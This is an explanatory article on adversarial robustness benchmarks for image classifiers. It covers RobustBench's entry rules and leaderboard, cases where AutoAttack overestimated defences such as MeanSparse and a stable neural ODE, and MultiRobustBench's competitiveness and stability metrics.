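A fixed suite of attacks works well on some kinds of model and badly on others. Croce and colleagues impose three restrictions to exclude the kinds on which it works badly.

RobustBench accepts only models whose gradients with respect to the input image are generally non-zero. A defence that rounds its input to a few levels, for example, has a zero gradient almost everywhere. It can then be tested only with attacks that use just the network's outputs, which are usually weaker, or with an attack written for that particular defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence based solely on zero gradients that achieved competitive robustness, so they did not expect the rule to exclude much of value.

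The model must also be deterministic. If the label can change from run to run, "classified correctly under every allowed change" needs a new definition before anyone can measure it. Averaging gradients over many runs helps the attacker, but Tramèr and colleagues had shown it is not always enough. Croce and colleagues concede that randomness can improve robustness and support mathematical guarantees.

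The last restriction rules out an optimisation loop inside the classifier. Some defences run a small search on each input image, for example for a cleaner image close to it, and classify the result. To attack such a model with gradients, an evaluator has to differentiate through the whole search, which is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation. Successful attacks on these models have usually needed loss functions designed by hand.

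Croce and colleagues justify the restrictions by arguing that defences of these kinds often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them if a reliable standard test appears. The project documentation still included the restrictions in 2026. The leaderboard therefore excludes diffusion-based purification, which depends on randomness. Researchers have to evaluate it separately and should be careful when comparing the results with leaderboard scores.

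Models with provable robustness may enter if they meet the same conditions. One small five-layer network on the CIFAR-10 list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the two, so AutoAttack failed to find an existing adversarial change for at most 40 of the 10,000 images. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and AutoAttack's error may differ on the much larger networks at the top of the list.

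### What developers have to submit

Besides meeting the three restrictions, a new entry needs a public paper that describes the method, and the developers must share the model's weights with the maintainers. If they send the weights privately by email, the model appears on the leaderboard but not in the Model Zoo, the project's collection of downloadable networks. The maintainers then run the standard evaluation independently of the developers.

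If a model's developers have run AutoAttack themselves, Croce and colleagues also allow a temporary entry without weights. They mark it as unverified and may remove it if the developers never provide the weights. Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation of an existing entry through a form on the project's code repository.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Croce and colleagues do not require developers to state which data they used to choose the checkpoint they enter. A team could save 200 checkpoints during training, test them all on the 10,000 test images and submit the best. The maintainers' run would confirm the score because it uses the same images. The paper's example of the file that accompanies an entry has twelve fields, including the architecture, the budget, whether training used additional data, the robust accuracy in the original paper and the AutoAttack figure, but no field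 for the images used to choose the checkpoint.

The independent run therefore protects against wrong scores caused by a weak attack, a mistake in the developers' code or misreporting, but it cannot detect whether the developers used the test set to select their model.

### How to read a row

The entry that led the CIFAR-10 l-infinity list in 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues, shows what each column holds. (A WideResNet is a common type of image network; the two numbers give its depth and width.)

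| Column | Meaning | Value for this entry |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | Clean accuracy | 92.23% |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | Result of the standard run | 66.58% |
| Best known robust accuracy | Lowest figure from any accepted evaluation | 66.56% |
| AA eval. potentially unreliable | Warning that AutoAttack may have missed too much | No |
| Extra data | Whether training used images from outside the dataset | Yes |
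| Architecture | Type and size of network | WideResNet-70-16 |
| Venue | Where and when the paper appeared | Preprint, March 2021 |

The maintainers rank entries by best known robust accuracy. For this entry, that figure is 0.02 points lower than the AutoAttack figure because Rebuffi and colleagues also ran MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, and it made the model misclassify two more images. Eleven entries on the list have a correction of this kind, between 0.01 and 0.13 points.

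The two robust accuracies are identical in 83 of the 99 rows. This may be because other attacks did not lower the accuracy further, or because nobody submitted one. The reliability warning is "Unknown" in 32 rows, most of them for older models.

### The standings in April 2026

On 2 April 2026 the CIFAR-10 l-infinity list had 98 robust models and one ordinary network for comparison, up from 63 entries in 2021. The best entry comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It classifies 93.68% of unmodified images correctly and 73.71% under attack. These are the seven highest entries, as RobustBench ranks them:

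| Rank | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson, 2024, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse added to the network at rank 1 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson, 2024, WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Peng, 2023, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang, 2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
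| 6 | MixedNUTS, 2024, two combined networks | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 7 | MeanSparse added to the network at rank 4 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

The leader of 2021 is now in eleventh place, and the top score has risen by about seven points in five years. Nearly all the networks in the table get some of their robustness from training on tens or hundreds of millions of computer-generated images. No entry on the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 list comes from a paper later than 2024, so the standings show what developers submitted more than the state of current research.

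CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and only 500 training images per class, and robust accuracy on it is much lower. On 3 April 2026 RobustBench listed 38 models for CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 led with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. A MeanSparse version of the same network was second with 42.25% robust accuracy, and MixedNUTS was third with 41.80%.

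A higher rank does not necessarily mean a better training method. Rebuffi and colleagues have four CIFAR-10 entries that use the same method and one million synthetic images each. Their best known robust accuracy ranges from 56.66% for a small PreActResNet-18 to 64.58% for a WideResNet-106-16. The choice of network therefore accounts for almost eight points, more than the record has risen since 2021. Croce and colleagues put such differences in notes beneath the paper titles, along with special aims such as a compressed model or fast training, so a reader comparing methods needs to read the notes before the rank.

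### How much clean accuracy these models give up

The comparison network at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list had ordinary training. It has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. One such row gives little idea of what robustness costs, because the robust models use many different architectures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the cost for all 186 robust models on four of the project's lists. His measure is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of a "vanilla" model, one without adversarial training:

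$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a_{\text{robust}} - a_{\text{vanilla}}$$

The result depends heavily on which vanilla model serves as the reference. Bunzel used several, including the best model on a public accuracy leaderboard and a model with the same or a similar architecture. These are his averages, in percentage points:

| List | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best vanilla model | Against a matched architecture |
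|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The comparison with matched architectures is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the best vanilla models use newer designs. However, many robust models use architectures with no published vanilla accuracy, so Bunzel substituted a related network in 94 of the 184 matches. For the WideResNet-70-16, for instance, Bunzel used the accuracy of a much smaller WideResNet-40-8. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.47 to 13.96 points, while the CIFAR-10 l-infinity figure changes little, from 7.59 to 7.92.

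Averages over the whole list also include models that nobody would now choose. On CIFAR-10, the small network with the provable guarantee has the largest loss in clean accuracy, 54.77 points. The current leader is 5.82 points below the best vanilla model's 99.50%. The average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 86.99% for those from 2019 to 91.42% for those from 2024, so the loss has shrunk, though part of that improvement comes from bigger networks and more training data.

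The measured loss in clean accuracy can differ by more than a percentage point between two reasonable baselines. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 has 92.44% clean accuracy, which is 2.3 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard and 3.6 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel takes from the literature for the same architecture. Developers therefore have some room to choose a baseline that makes the loss look smaller.

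Bunzel takes robust accuracy from the AutoAttack column and names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. RobustBench ranks that network second because an attack designed for it lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

### k-winners-take-all and the 0.2-point flag

Xiao and colleagues call their discontinuous defence k-winners-take-all because it keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Its gradients are unreliable but not generally zero, so the network meets the leaderboard's restrictions.

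Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and more than ten points of the drop came from Square Attack. Croce and colleagues recognised this as a warning sign and reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which reduced robust accuracy to 7.40%.

Restarts matter because Square Attack is a random search. Suppose that a single run has a 5% chance of breaking a particular image. If the runs are independent, 30 of them have a chance of

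$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

An image that looks robust after one run of Square Attack can therefore be quite easy to break. Restarting the attack matters much less for a network with useful gradients, because the other attacks have already broken most of these images.

The episode led Croce and colleagues to add a warning to AutoAttack. The program now flags a model whenever Square Attack lowers its robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points below the result of the gradient-based attacks, or more than 20 additional images out of 10,000. The flag does not change the score, but it indicates that the gradients may be misleading and that the model needs an adaptive attack.

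Even 7.40% probably overstates the method's robustness. A footnote in RobustBench cites an adaptive evaluation that reduced a different k-winners-take-all network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, to 0.16% robust accuracy. The maintainers did not copy that number into the row because it was measured on different weights. The "best known" column records what someone has demonstrated on the submitted model, so a reader has to judge the underlying idea separately.

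### A neural ODE that fell to its base model's attacks

Kang and colleagues' stable neural ODE (2021) added a block to an existing robust network, the WideResNet-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues that led the leaderboard in 2021. The block passes the network's features through a differential equation with stable equilibrium points. Kang and colleagues hoped that a slightly altered image would settle at the same point as the original.

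Under AutoAttack, the new network, a neural ODE, had 71.28% robust accuracy, 4.70 points more than its base model's 66.58%, which would have been a large advance. According to the maintainers' note, its robust accuracy fell to 64.20% when the evaluation included transferred attacks, which were images altered by running Auto-PGD on the base model. That is 2.36 points below the best known figure for the base model.

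This transfer attack doesn't need gradients through the differential equation. The two networks share most of their computation, and a picture that fools the base network often fools the extended one too. The transferred pictures fooled the neural ODE on 708 images where AutoAttack, with full access to it, had failed. Presumably the added block gave AutoAttack misleading gradients and left most of the original weaknesses in place.

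The leaderboard flags this entry as potentially unreliable. Going by the AutoAttack column alone, it would be in fifth place; it is in sixteenth.

### MeanSparse and an approximation of the gradient

MeanSparse, published in 2024 by Amini and colleagues, is also added to a trained network. It inserts an operator that removes some of the variation in the network's internal features around their means. For example, if a feature has a mean of 2.0, a simplified operator might replace every value between 1.5 and 2.5 with 2.0. A value of 2.3 becomes 2.0, while 2.8 stays as it is. This is intended to protect against small changes by an attacker, since moving the feature from 2.3 to 2.4 still gives an output of 2.0.

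The operator also removes information that gradient-based attacks use. Its output is flat between 1.5 and 2.5, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show that increasing the input from 2.3 to 2.6 would change the output. Many other features still have useful gradients, so Auto-PGD still works, but less well.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, the technique behind Athalye and colleagues' attack on thermometer encoding. Let $g$ be the awkward operation, $f$ the rest of the network after it, and $h$ a smooth function that roughly resembles $g$. The attacker computes the output with $g$ but replaces its derivative with that of $h$:

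$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)} \cdot \nabla_x h(x)$$

An obvious choice for the simplified operator is $h(x)=x$, which treats the operator as if it were absent during the backward pass. The gradient then includes every feature, even those in the flat region. This gradient is an approximation and may point in a poor direction, but it can't produce a false success because the attacker still tests the altered picture on the real network.

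Adding BPDA to both versions of Auto-PGD lowered the robust accuracy of the MeanSparse entries below that of the networks they were meant to improve. The table also includes the neural ODE. The base figures are the best known, and the "apparent gain" comes from comparing the two AutoAttack scores.

| Modified network | AutoAttack | Best known | Base model, best known | Apparent gain | Difference after revision |
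|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% | +2.11 | −0.41 |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | +4.70 | −2.36 |

On the other lists, the revised scores of MeanSparse networks are also lower than those of unmodified networks of the same design. Bunzel gives the AutoAttack score of a MeanSparse network on the CIFAR-10 l-2 list as 87.28%, but the revised score in the documentation from Croce and colleagues is 84.33%. The unmodified network scores 84.97%. On ImageNet, Bunzel gives 62.12% for a MeanSparse network based on the Swin-L transformer, and the revised score is 58.92%. The two unmodified Swin-L models score 59.56% and 59.68%.

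None of the three MeanSparse entries in the table carries the reliability flag, unlike those for k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE. The flag is added when Square Attack succeeds on many images where the gradient-based attacks failed, and on MeanSparse Square Attack apparently failed on those images too. With 5,000 queries, it is fairly weak against a robust network. It cannot reveal an overestimate of two or three points that only an attack with better gradients would find, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a score is accurate.

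### When a gain of one point means little

Each robust accuracy on the leaderboard is an upper bound. Write $S$ for the measured score, $R$ for the true robust accuracy and $m$ for the share of images that the model would fail on but that the attack missed, so that $S = R + m$. The difference between a modified network and its base is then

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{base}} = (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{base}}) + (m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{base}})$$

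A developer wants to know the first bracket but measures the sum. Running the same attack on both networks cancels the second bracket only if the attack misses equally many images on each. Equal misses are a reasonable assumption for two networks with the same design and similar training, but not when the modification interferes with gradients. In the four pairs above, the adaptive attacks showed that AutoAttack had missed at least 2.18, 3.14, 2.53 and 7.08 points on the modified networks, each more than the apparent gain.

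The best MeanSparse network is probably less robust than its base model, although the revised scores don't compare them equally. Only the modified networks faced an attack designed for them, and a stronger attack might lower the base models' scores too. For the best MeanSparse network to be more robust than its base, AutoAttack's estimate of the base model's robustness would have to be more than 0.61 points too high. Extra attacks on plain adversarially trained networks have usually lowered the estimate by only a few hundredths of a point.

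Sampling error makes the smallest differences less certain. If a MeanSparse network and its base disagree on 5% of the attacked images, the standard error of their difference on 10,000 images is about 0.22 points. Chance could then explain a deficit of 0.41 points, but not one of 2.13. The revised figures remove the evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness, though they do not prove that it always does harm.

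### AutoAE and MALT

One response to these failures is a stronger fixed suite. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, let a program called AutoAE choose the attacks. AutoAE starts with an empty suite. In each round, it considers every available attack $A$ at several numbers of iterations $t$ and adds the pair that breaks the most new images per iteration:

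$$\frac{Q(E \oplus \langle A,t\rangle) - Q(E)}{t}$$

Here $E$ is the current suite and $Q$ is the share of images it breaks. If one attack breaks 40 of 100 images in 50 iterations and another breaks 44 in 100, AutoAE adds the first attack first, because it breaks 0.8 images per iteration compared with 0.44. AutoAE then counts only the images that the second attack breaks and the first one missed. If there are six, the second attack's value drops to 0.06 images per iteration, and AutoAE may add an attack that is weaker overall but breaks different images before it. The program stops when no attack improves the suite or when the next addition would push it past 1,000 iterations.

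Liu and colleagues prove that AutoAE, which is built with this simple rule, reaches at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and the same number of iterations. The proof uses the fact that adding an attack to a suite never helps more than adding it to a smaller part of the same suite. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the suite, so experiments are needed to show whether the suite also works on other defences.

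Liu and colleagues built one suite of attacks for each norm, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two rather weak robust networks, then ranked 49th and 14th on their respective lists. They used no test images to build the suites. The l-infinity suite has four attacks and the l-2 suite has three. They then ran the suites unchanged on 45 leading defences from the leaderboard. In all but one case, the measured robust accuracy was at least as low as with AutoAttack and an earlier automated method, and in 29 cases it was lower than the best known value.

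AutoAE lowered scores on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity list only slightly. One network's robust accuracy fell from 60.97% to 60.88% and another's from 60.41% to 60.32%, a difference of nine images each, while the score of the leader at the time fell from 66.56% to 66.53%. These results support AutoAttack's scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks at least as much as they undermine them, since a suite built by a different procedure fooled the networks on almost the same images.

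Unlike AutoAttack, AutoAE has no black-box attack, because its pool of candidates contained only gradient-based attacks and left out Square Attack. It would probably do badly on a network like k-winners-take-all, and there would be no black-box result to reveal the failure.

MALT, a 2024 attack by Melamed and colleagues, produced the latest such corrections on the CIFAR-100 list. According to RobustBench, it lowered the leading network's score from 42.67% to 42.66% (one image) and that of a smaller network by Wang and colleagues from 38.83% to 38.77% (six images). On the same list, BPDA removed 253 images from the MeanSparse network's score. Against a defence that distorts gradients, understanding the distortion is far more useful than slightly improving a general-purpose attack.

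### A standard test or an attack for each defence

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench after several earlier attempts had problems. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 compared the best defences at the time and then ended. The DEEPSEC benchmark averaged performance over several attacks, although an attacker needs only one that works. The RobustML website collected claims about defences and outside evaluations, but it had no standard attack and relied on volunteers, who submitted evaluations too infrequently.

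An adaptive attack takes an expert days or weeks, and its result depends on that expert's skill. If one defence has 60% robust accuracy after a brilliant attack and another has 63% after a careless one, readers can learn little about the defences from their ranking. A standard test avoids this problem by running the same attack with the same effort on every entry, however obscure its paper, and anyone can repeat the run. In the current RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues maintain that evaluators can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks, provided that the benchmark restricts which models may enter.

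For plain adversarial training, corrections of only a few hundredths of a point suggest that the scores are reliable. The best counterexample is MeanSparse, which met the restrictions, passed the automatic check and had the highest AutoAttack score on the list, but that score was more than two points too high. Because the test is fixed and public, developers can also run it as often as they like and keep any change that raises the score, including changes that confuse the attack without making the network more robust. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Croce and colleagues anticipated this danger, which they call overadaptation, and gave it as their reason for welcoming adaptive evaluations.

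RobustBench screens every entry with the standard test and corrects some of them using adaptive attacks, but it is hard to decide which entries need correcting. The flag caught k-winners-take-all but missed MeanSparse, so something else has to prompt an expert to look. For any defence that modifies an existing network, evaluators can start by attacking the base network and feeding the resulting images to the modified one. This requires only one more pass per image through the new network, and it would have been enough to expose the neural ODE's weakness. If the modification has flat or discontinuous parts, evaluators should also run BPDA before claiming a gain of a point or two.

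Some corrections are missing from RobustBench. Liu and colleagues list a best known value of 59.38% for Carmon and colleagues' network, from an automated attack search published in 2021. Five years later, the network's row in RobustBench still shows 59.53% in both columns. The leaderboard also lacks the lower values that AutoAE found for several other networks. The differences are tiny, but in practice "best known" means the lowest figure that someone has submitted and the maintainers have entered.

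## MultiRobustBench: nine attack types at twenty strengths

RobustBench ranks models under one norm and one budget at a time, but an attacker who fails with l-infinity changes can switch to another kind. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, covering nine types at 20 strengths each. Averaged over the attacks, the best model reached about two thirds of the accuracy of models trained for each attack. All 16 models failed almost completely against at least one attack.

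### Why training against one norm leaves gaps

Adversarial training exposes a network only to the changes that its training attack can make. An l-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each colour value by at most 8 levels, so training against it does not cover the larger changes that l-1 and spatial attacks can make. The l-1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the strongest l-1 attack in MultiRobustBench has a budget of 30, enough to turn ten black pixels white while leaving the rest of the picture alone. Spatial attacks move pixels instead of recolouring them. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by a tenth of a pixel changes some colour values by about 25 levels, although a person would hardly notice.

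Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, reported that across ten RobustBench models, average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points below the l-infinity figure, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it. Models trained for l-infinity were usually weakest against l-1 attacks. These numbers are a rough guide at best, because they come from a preprint by one independent researcher, and its abstract describes the 23.5 points differently, as the gap between average and worst case.

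Training against one attack can also lower robustness to another. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an l-infinity-robust network on one attack after another, for three epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Fine-tuning on l-infinity attacks raised l-2 accuracy by 7.7 points, but fine-tuning on l-2 attacks lowered l-infinity accuracy by 10.5 points. Over all pairs of attacks, the losses outweighed the gains. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning for more than three epochs would avoid some of the odder results, such as the network becoming weaker against the same attack it was trained on.

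### A game with two sets of attacks

Dai and colleagues describe the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. They call each attack a perturbation function. It takes a picture $x$, its label $y$ and a model $h$, and returns the permitted picture that raises the model's loss most:

$$P(x,y,h) = \arg\max_{z \in C(x)} L\big(h(z),\,y\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $C(x)$ is the set of pictures that the attacker may produce from $x$. An l-2 attack with a budget of 0.5 and one with a budget of 0.625 have different permitted sets, so they count as two attacks. The game has three steps:

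1. The rules fix a set $K$ of attacks that can occur at test time, a knowledge set $K_{\text{learner}}$ of attacks that the defender may use, and a threshold $\gamma$.
2. The defender produces a model from the training images and the knowledge set.
3. The defender wins if the model's error over $K$ is at most $\gamma$ times the lowest error that any model of the permitted kind could achieve.

For example, if the best possible model has an error of 30% and $\gamma$ is 1.2, the defender wins with an error of 36% or less. The error over many attacks can be an average, the error under the worst attack, or a list of errors with a separate threshold for each attack. With a list, the defender has to meet every threshold.

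The overlap between the two sets determines how much the defender knows.

| Setting | Relation between the sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | $K_{\text{learner}} = K$ | Training and testing on the same l-1, l-2 and l-infinity attacks |
| Partial knowledge | The sets differ but share some attacks | Training on l-2 attacks, testing on l-2 and spatial attacks |
| No knowledge | The sets share no attacks | Preparing for faint changes when the attacker sticks a visible patch on the picture |

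Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic setting for image classification. Attackers can use well-known methods but can also invent new ones.

### The knowledge set also limits model selection

A defender is restricted to a knowledge set only if neither training nor model selection uses information about attacks outside it. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues mention queries as one way of using such information, so merely running an outside attack on a candidate model counts as using it.

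Suppose a developer trains a network against l-2 attacks and saves 40 checkpoints. The last 20 have nearly the same l-2 accuracy, so she runs elastic attacks on them and keeps the one that does best. She can truthfully write that she trained the network only on l-2 attacks, but elastic attacks now belong to her knowledge set. Her elastic score no longer measures robustness to an unforeseen attack, because she used elastic attacks to choose the checkpoint.

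The same applies to setting a step size, choosing between two training methods, or deciding when a training curriculum should move on to harder attacks. Reserving attack types is a separate precaution from reserving images. The developer would have broken the restriction even if the elastic test had used validation images. Choosing a checkpoint with l-2 attacks alone, which the knowledge set allows, would still misuse the test images if those attacks were run on them.

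### The competitiveness ratio

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so a low accuracy can reflect a weak model or a strong attack. Dai and colleagues correct for this by dividing a model's accuracy under each attack, $\text{acc}(h,P)$, by the best accuracy that any model could reach under that attack, $\text{acc}^*(P)$. They call the result the competitiveness ratio (CR) and summarise it in two ways:

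$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P \in K} \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)} \qquad\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P \in K} \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

Three invented attacks show how far apart the two can be.

| Attack | Model | Reference | Ratio × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 80 |
| B | 45% | 60% | 75 |
| C | 2% | 50% | 4 |

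The average CR is (80 + 75 + 4)/3 = 53, and the worst-case CR is 4. If the developer improves the model until it matches the reference on attack A, the average rises to almost 60 while the worst case stays at 4.

Dividing the average accuracies instead, 35.7% by 61.7%, would give 57.8. Dai and colleagues also tried this method, which gave higher scores but the same top three models. They preferred separate ratios because each compares the model with the reference on one specific attack.

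The worst-case CR is more lenient than AutoAttack's worst-case rule, which counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 5 of ten and attack B breaks images 6 to 10. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the worst-case CR may be fairly high, but no image survives both. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) shows how large this difference can be. One network, trained against a distortion called glitch, has an average accuracy of 50.71% over twelve attacks and at least 13.73% under each, but only 2.8% of the images survive all twelve.

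### What the ResNet-18 reference does to the score

The best possible accuracy under an attack is unknown, so Dai and colleagues approximated it. For each attack, they trained three ResNet-18 networks, a fairly small standard design, directly against that attack for 100 epochs and averaged their accuracies. They used three more networks with ordinary training as the reference for unmodified images.

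A ratio can exceed 100 because the reference accuracy comes from a ResNet-18 and is not a true maximum. A larger network with more training data can beat it. If the reference has 50% accuracy and a WideResNet has 60%, the ratio is 120, and the extra 20 can offset a failure on another attack in the average. Dai and colleagues point out that the score can therefore reflect improvements in architecture. Average CR is reasonable for comparing finished models but less suitable for comparing training methods, unless the networks are the same size.

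The score also depends on how well adversarial training works against each attack. If the reference reaches only 12% where a better-trained network could reach 24%, every model's ratio on that attack is twice what it should be. A low reference also makes the ratio very sensitive to small changes in accuracy. One point of accuracy adds five points of CR when the reference is 20%, but only 1.1 when it is 90%.

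For each reference network, Dai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. This probably overstates the references' robustness slightly, which lowers all the ratios a little. If the choice raised a reference from 50% to 51%, a model with 40% accuracy would drop from 80 to 78.4. Since every model is compared with the same references, the ranking should hardly change.

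### The stability constant and near-ties

The second metric, the stability constant (SC), measures how sharply accuracy drops when a model moves from an attack in its knowledge set to an attack of similar difficulty. The difficulty $s(P)$ is the error of the ResNet-18 reference under attack $P$. The constant is the largest value of

$$\frac{|\text{acc}(h,P_1) - \text{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1) - s(P_2)|}$$

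where $P_1$ is in the knowledge set, $P_2$ is any other attack in $K$, and their difficulties differ by at most three percentage points. Lower is better.

The constant can become very large when the two reference errors are nearly equal, because their difference is the denominator. If a model has 70% accuracy under an l-2 attack from its knowledge set and 20% under a spatial attack, reference errors of 30% and 32% give a ratio of 50/2 = 25. With reference errors of 30% and 30.02%, the same 50-point drop gives 50/0.02 = 2,500. On the leaderboard, the constant reaches 5,823 for one model. Accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so the two reference errors behind that figure must be within 0.02 points of each other, a gap of less than two test images in 10,000, and the figure is large mostly because that gap is so small.

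Two models with the same knowledge set at least share the same candidate pairs and denominators, so comparing them makes more sense, which is also the advice on the MultiRobustBench website. Among the four models trained on l-2 attacks, for example, the constant ranges from 457.71 to 1,110. A network trained without adversarial examples has a constant of only 1.75, because its knowledge set contains only unmodified images and very few attacks are as easy as those. When Dai and colleagues narrowed the permitted difference from three points to one, the network's constant fell to 0.

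### The attacks and the 16 models

The nine attack types include changes limited by each of the three norms, colour changes, pixel shifts, changes to a compressed version of the picture, and changes limited by an estimate of how different two pictures look.

| Attack type | What the attacker changes | Strongest setting | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-1 | Colour values, with a limit on the sum of the changes | 30 | 1.5 |
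| l-2 | Colour values, with a limit on the length of the whole change | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| l-infinity | Colour values, with a limit on each one | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| ReColor | The mapping from old colours to new ones, kept similar for neighbouring pixels | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| StAdv | The position of each pixel | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Elastic | Pixel positions, following a smoothed pattern of movement | 1 | 0.05 |
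| l-1 JPEG | The numbers in the JPEG-encoded picture, with a limit on the sum | 20 | 1 |
| l-infinity JPEG | The same numbers, with a limit on each one | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| LPIPS | Anything that keeps the picture close in the internal features of a trained network | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The attack budgets extend well beyond the usual ones. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, more than three times RobustBench's limit, and the strongest l-2 attack has five times RobustBench's l-2 budget.

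Testing sixteen models against 180 attacks takes 2,880 evaluations. To save time, Dai and colleagues searched for the smallest strength that breaks each image. The search starts at the middle strength and moves up if the attack fails or down if it succeeds, so five attempts are enough to place an image among 20 strengths. The accuracy at any strength is then the share of images that break only at a higher strength or not at all. This method assumes that an attack that works at one strength also works at higher ones, which is true of a perfect attack and nearly true of a good one.

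For the three norms, MultiRobustBench ran only targeted FAB and Auto-PGD with the targeted loss, two of AutoAttack's four components. Without Square Attack, misleading gradients could go unnoticed, but that is less of a worry here because all 16 models get their robustness from training and meet the same restrictions as RobustBench entries. The colour and spatial attacks, which ran for 20 iterations each, have had much less scrutiny than AutoAttack.

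Six of the models use adversarial training against a single norm, l-2 or l-infinity, and two of these also use a million synthetic images. Another five train against l-1, l-2 and l-infinity attacks. Two of the five come from Tramèr and Boneh, who computed all three attacks on every training image and trained on either the average loss or the largest. Maini and colleagues built a single attack that at each step uses whichever norm raises the loss most. The other two come from Madaan and colleagues, who picked one of the three attacks at random for each image, which takes less compute, and combined it with learned noise.

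Perceptual adversarial training, from Laidlaw and colleagues, uses LPIPS-bounded attacks. Three entries add variation regularization, a penalty that keeps the network's scores similar for any two permitted versions of a picture. Dai and two colleagues had proposed this penalty earlier. The last entry, manifold regularization by Jin and Rinard, trains with random changes instead of adversarial examples.

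None of these developers trained on all nine attack types, so every model was trained with partial or no knowledge of the tested attacks. The leaderboard lists the percentage of attacks seen for each model, and the values match a count of the tested attacks that fall within its training budgets. For example, the training budgets of Madaan and colleagues cover five of the tested l-1 strengths, four l-2 strengths and six l-infinity strengths. Adding the case without an attack, which the metrics treat as a 181st attack, gives 16 of 181, or 8.84%, which is the published figure. Because the count is based on training budgets, it would miss a developer's use of elastic attacks to choose a checkpoint.

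### Good averages and near-total failures

The leaders by average CR are all WideResNet-28-10 networks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average CR |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, three norms, extra images | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, l-2, synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Madaan and colleagues, three norms | 81.45% | 63.54 |

The ranking by worst-case CR starts with three different models:

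| Model | Clean accuracy | Worst-case CR |
|---|---|---|
| Variation regularization with LPIPS attacks | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Manifold regularization | 72.14% | 2.47 |

Training on more attacks didn't guarantee a better average. Rebuffi and colleagues' network was trained only on l-2 attacks, 2.76% of the list, and came second, ahead of four of the five networks trained on all three norms. Jin and Rinard's network, which had no adversarial training, was in the top six. The three models with the best worst-case scores took places four to six by average CR and have the lowest clean accuracies on the leaderboard. Dai and colleagues suggest a trade-off between worst-case robustness and clean accuracy, but three models with scores near zero are only weak evidence for it.

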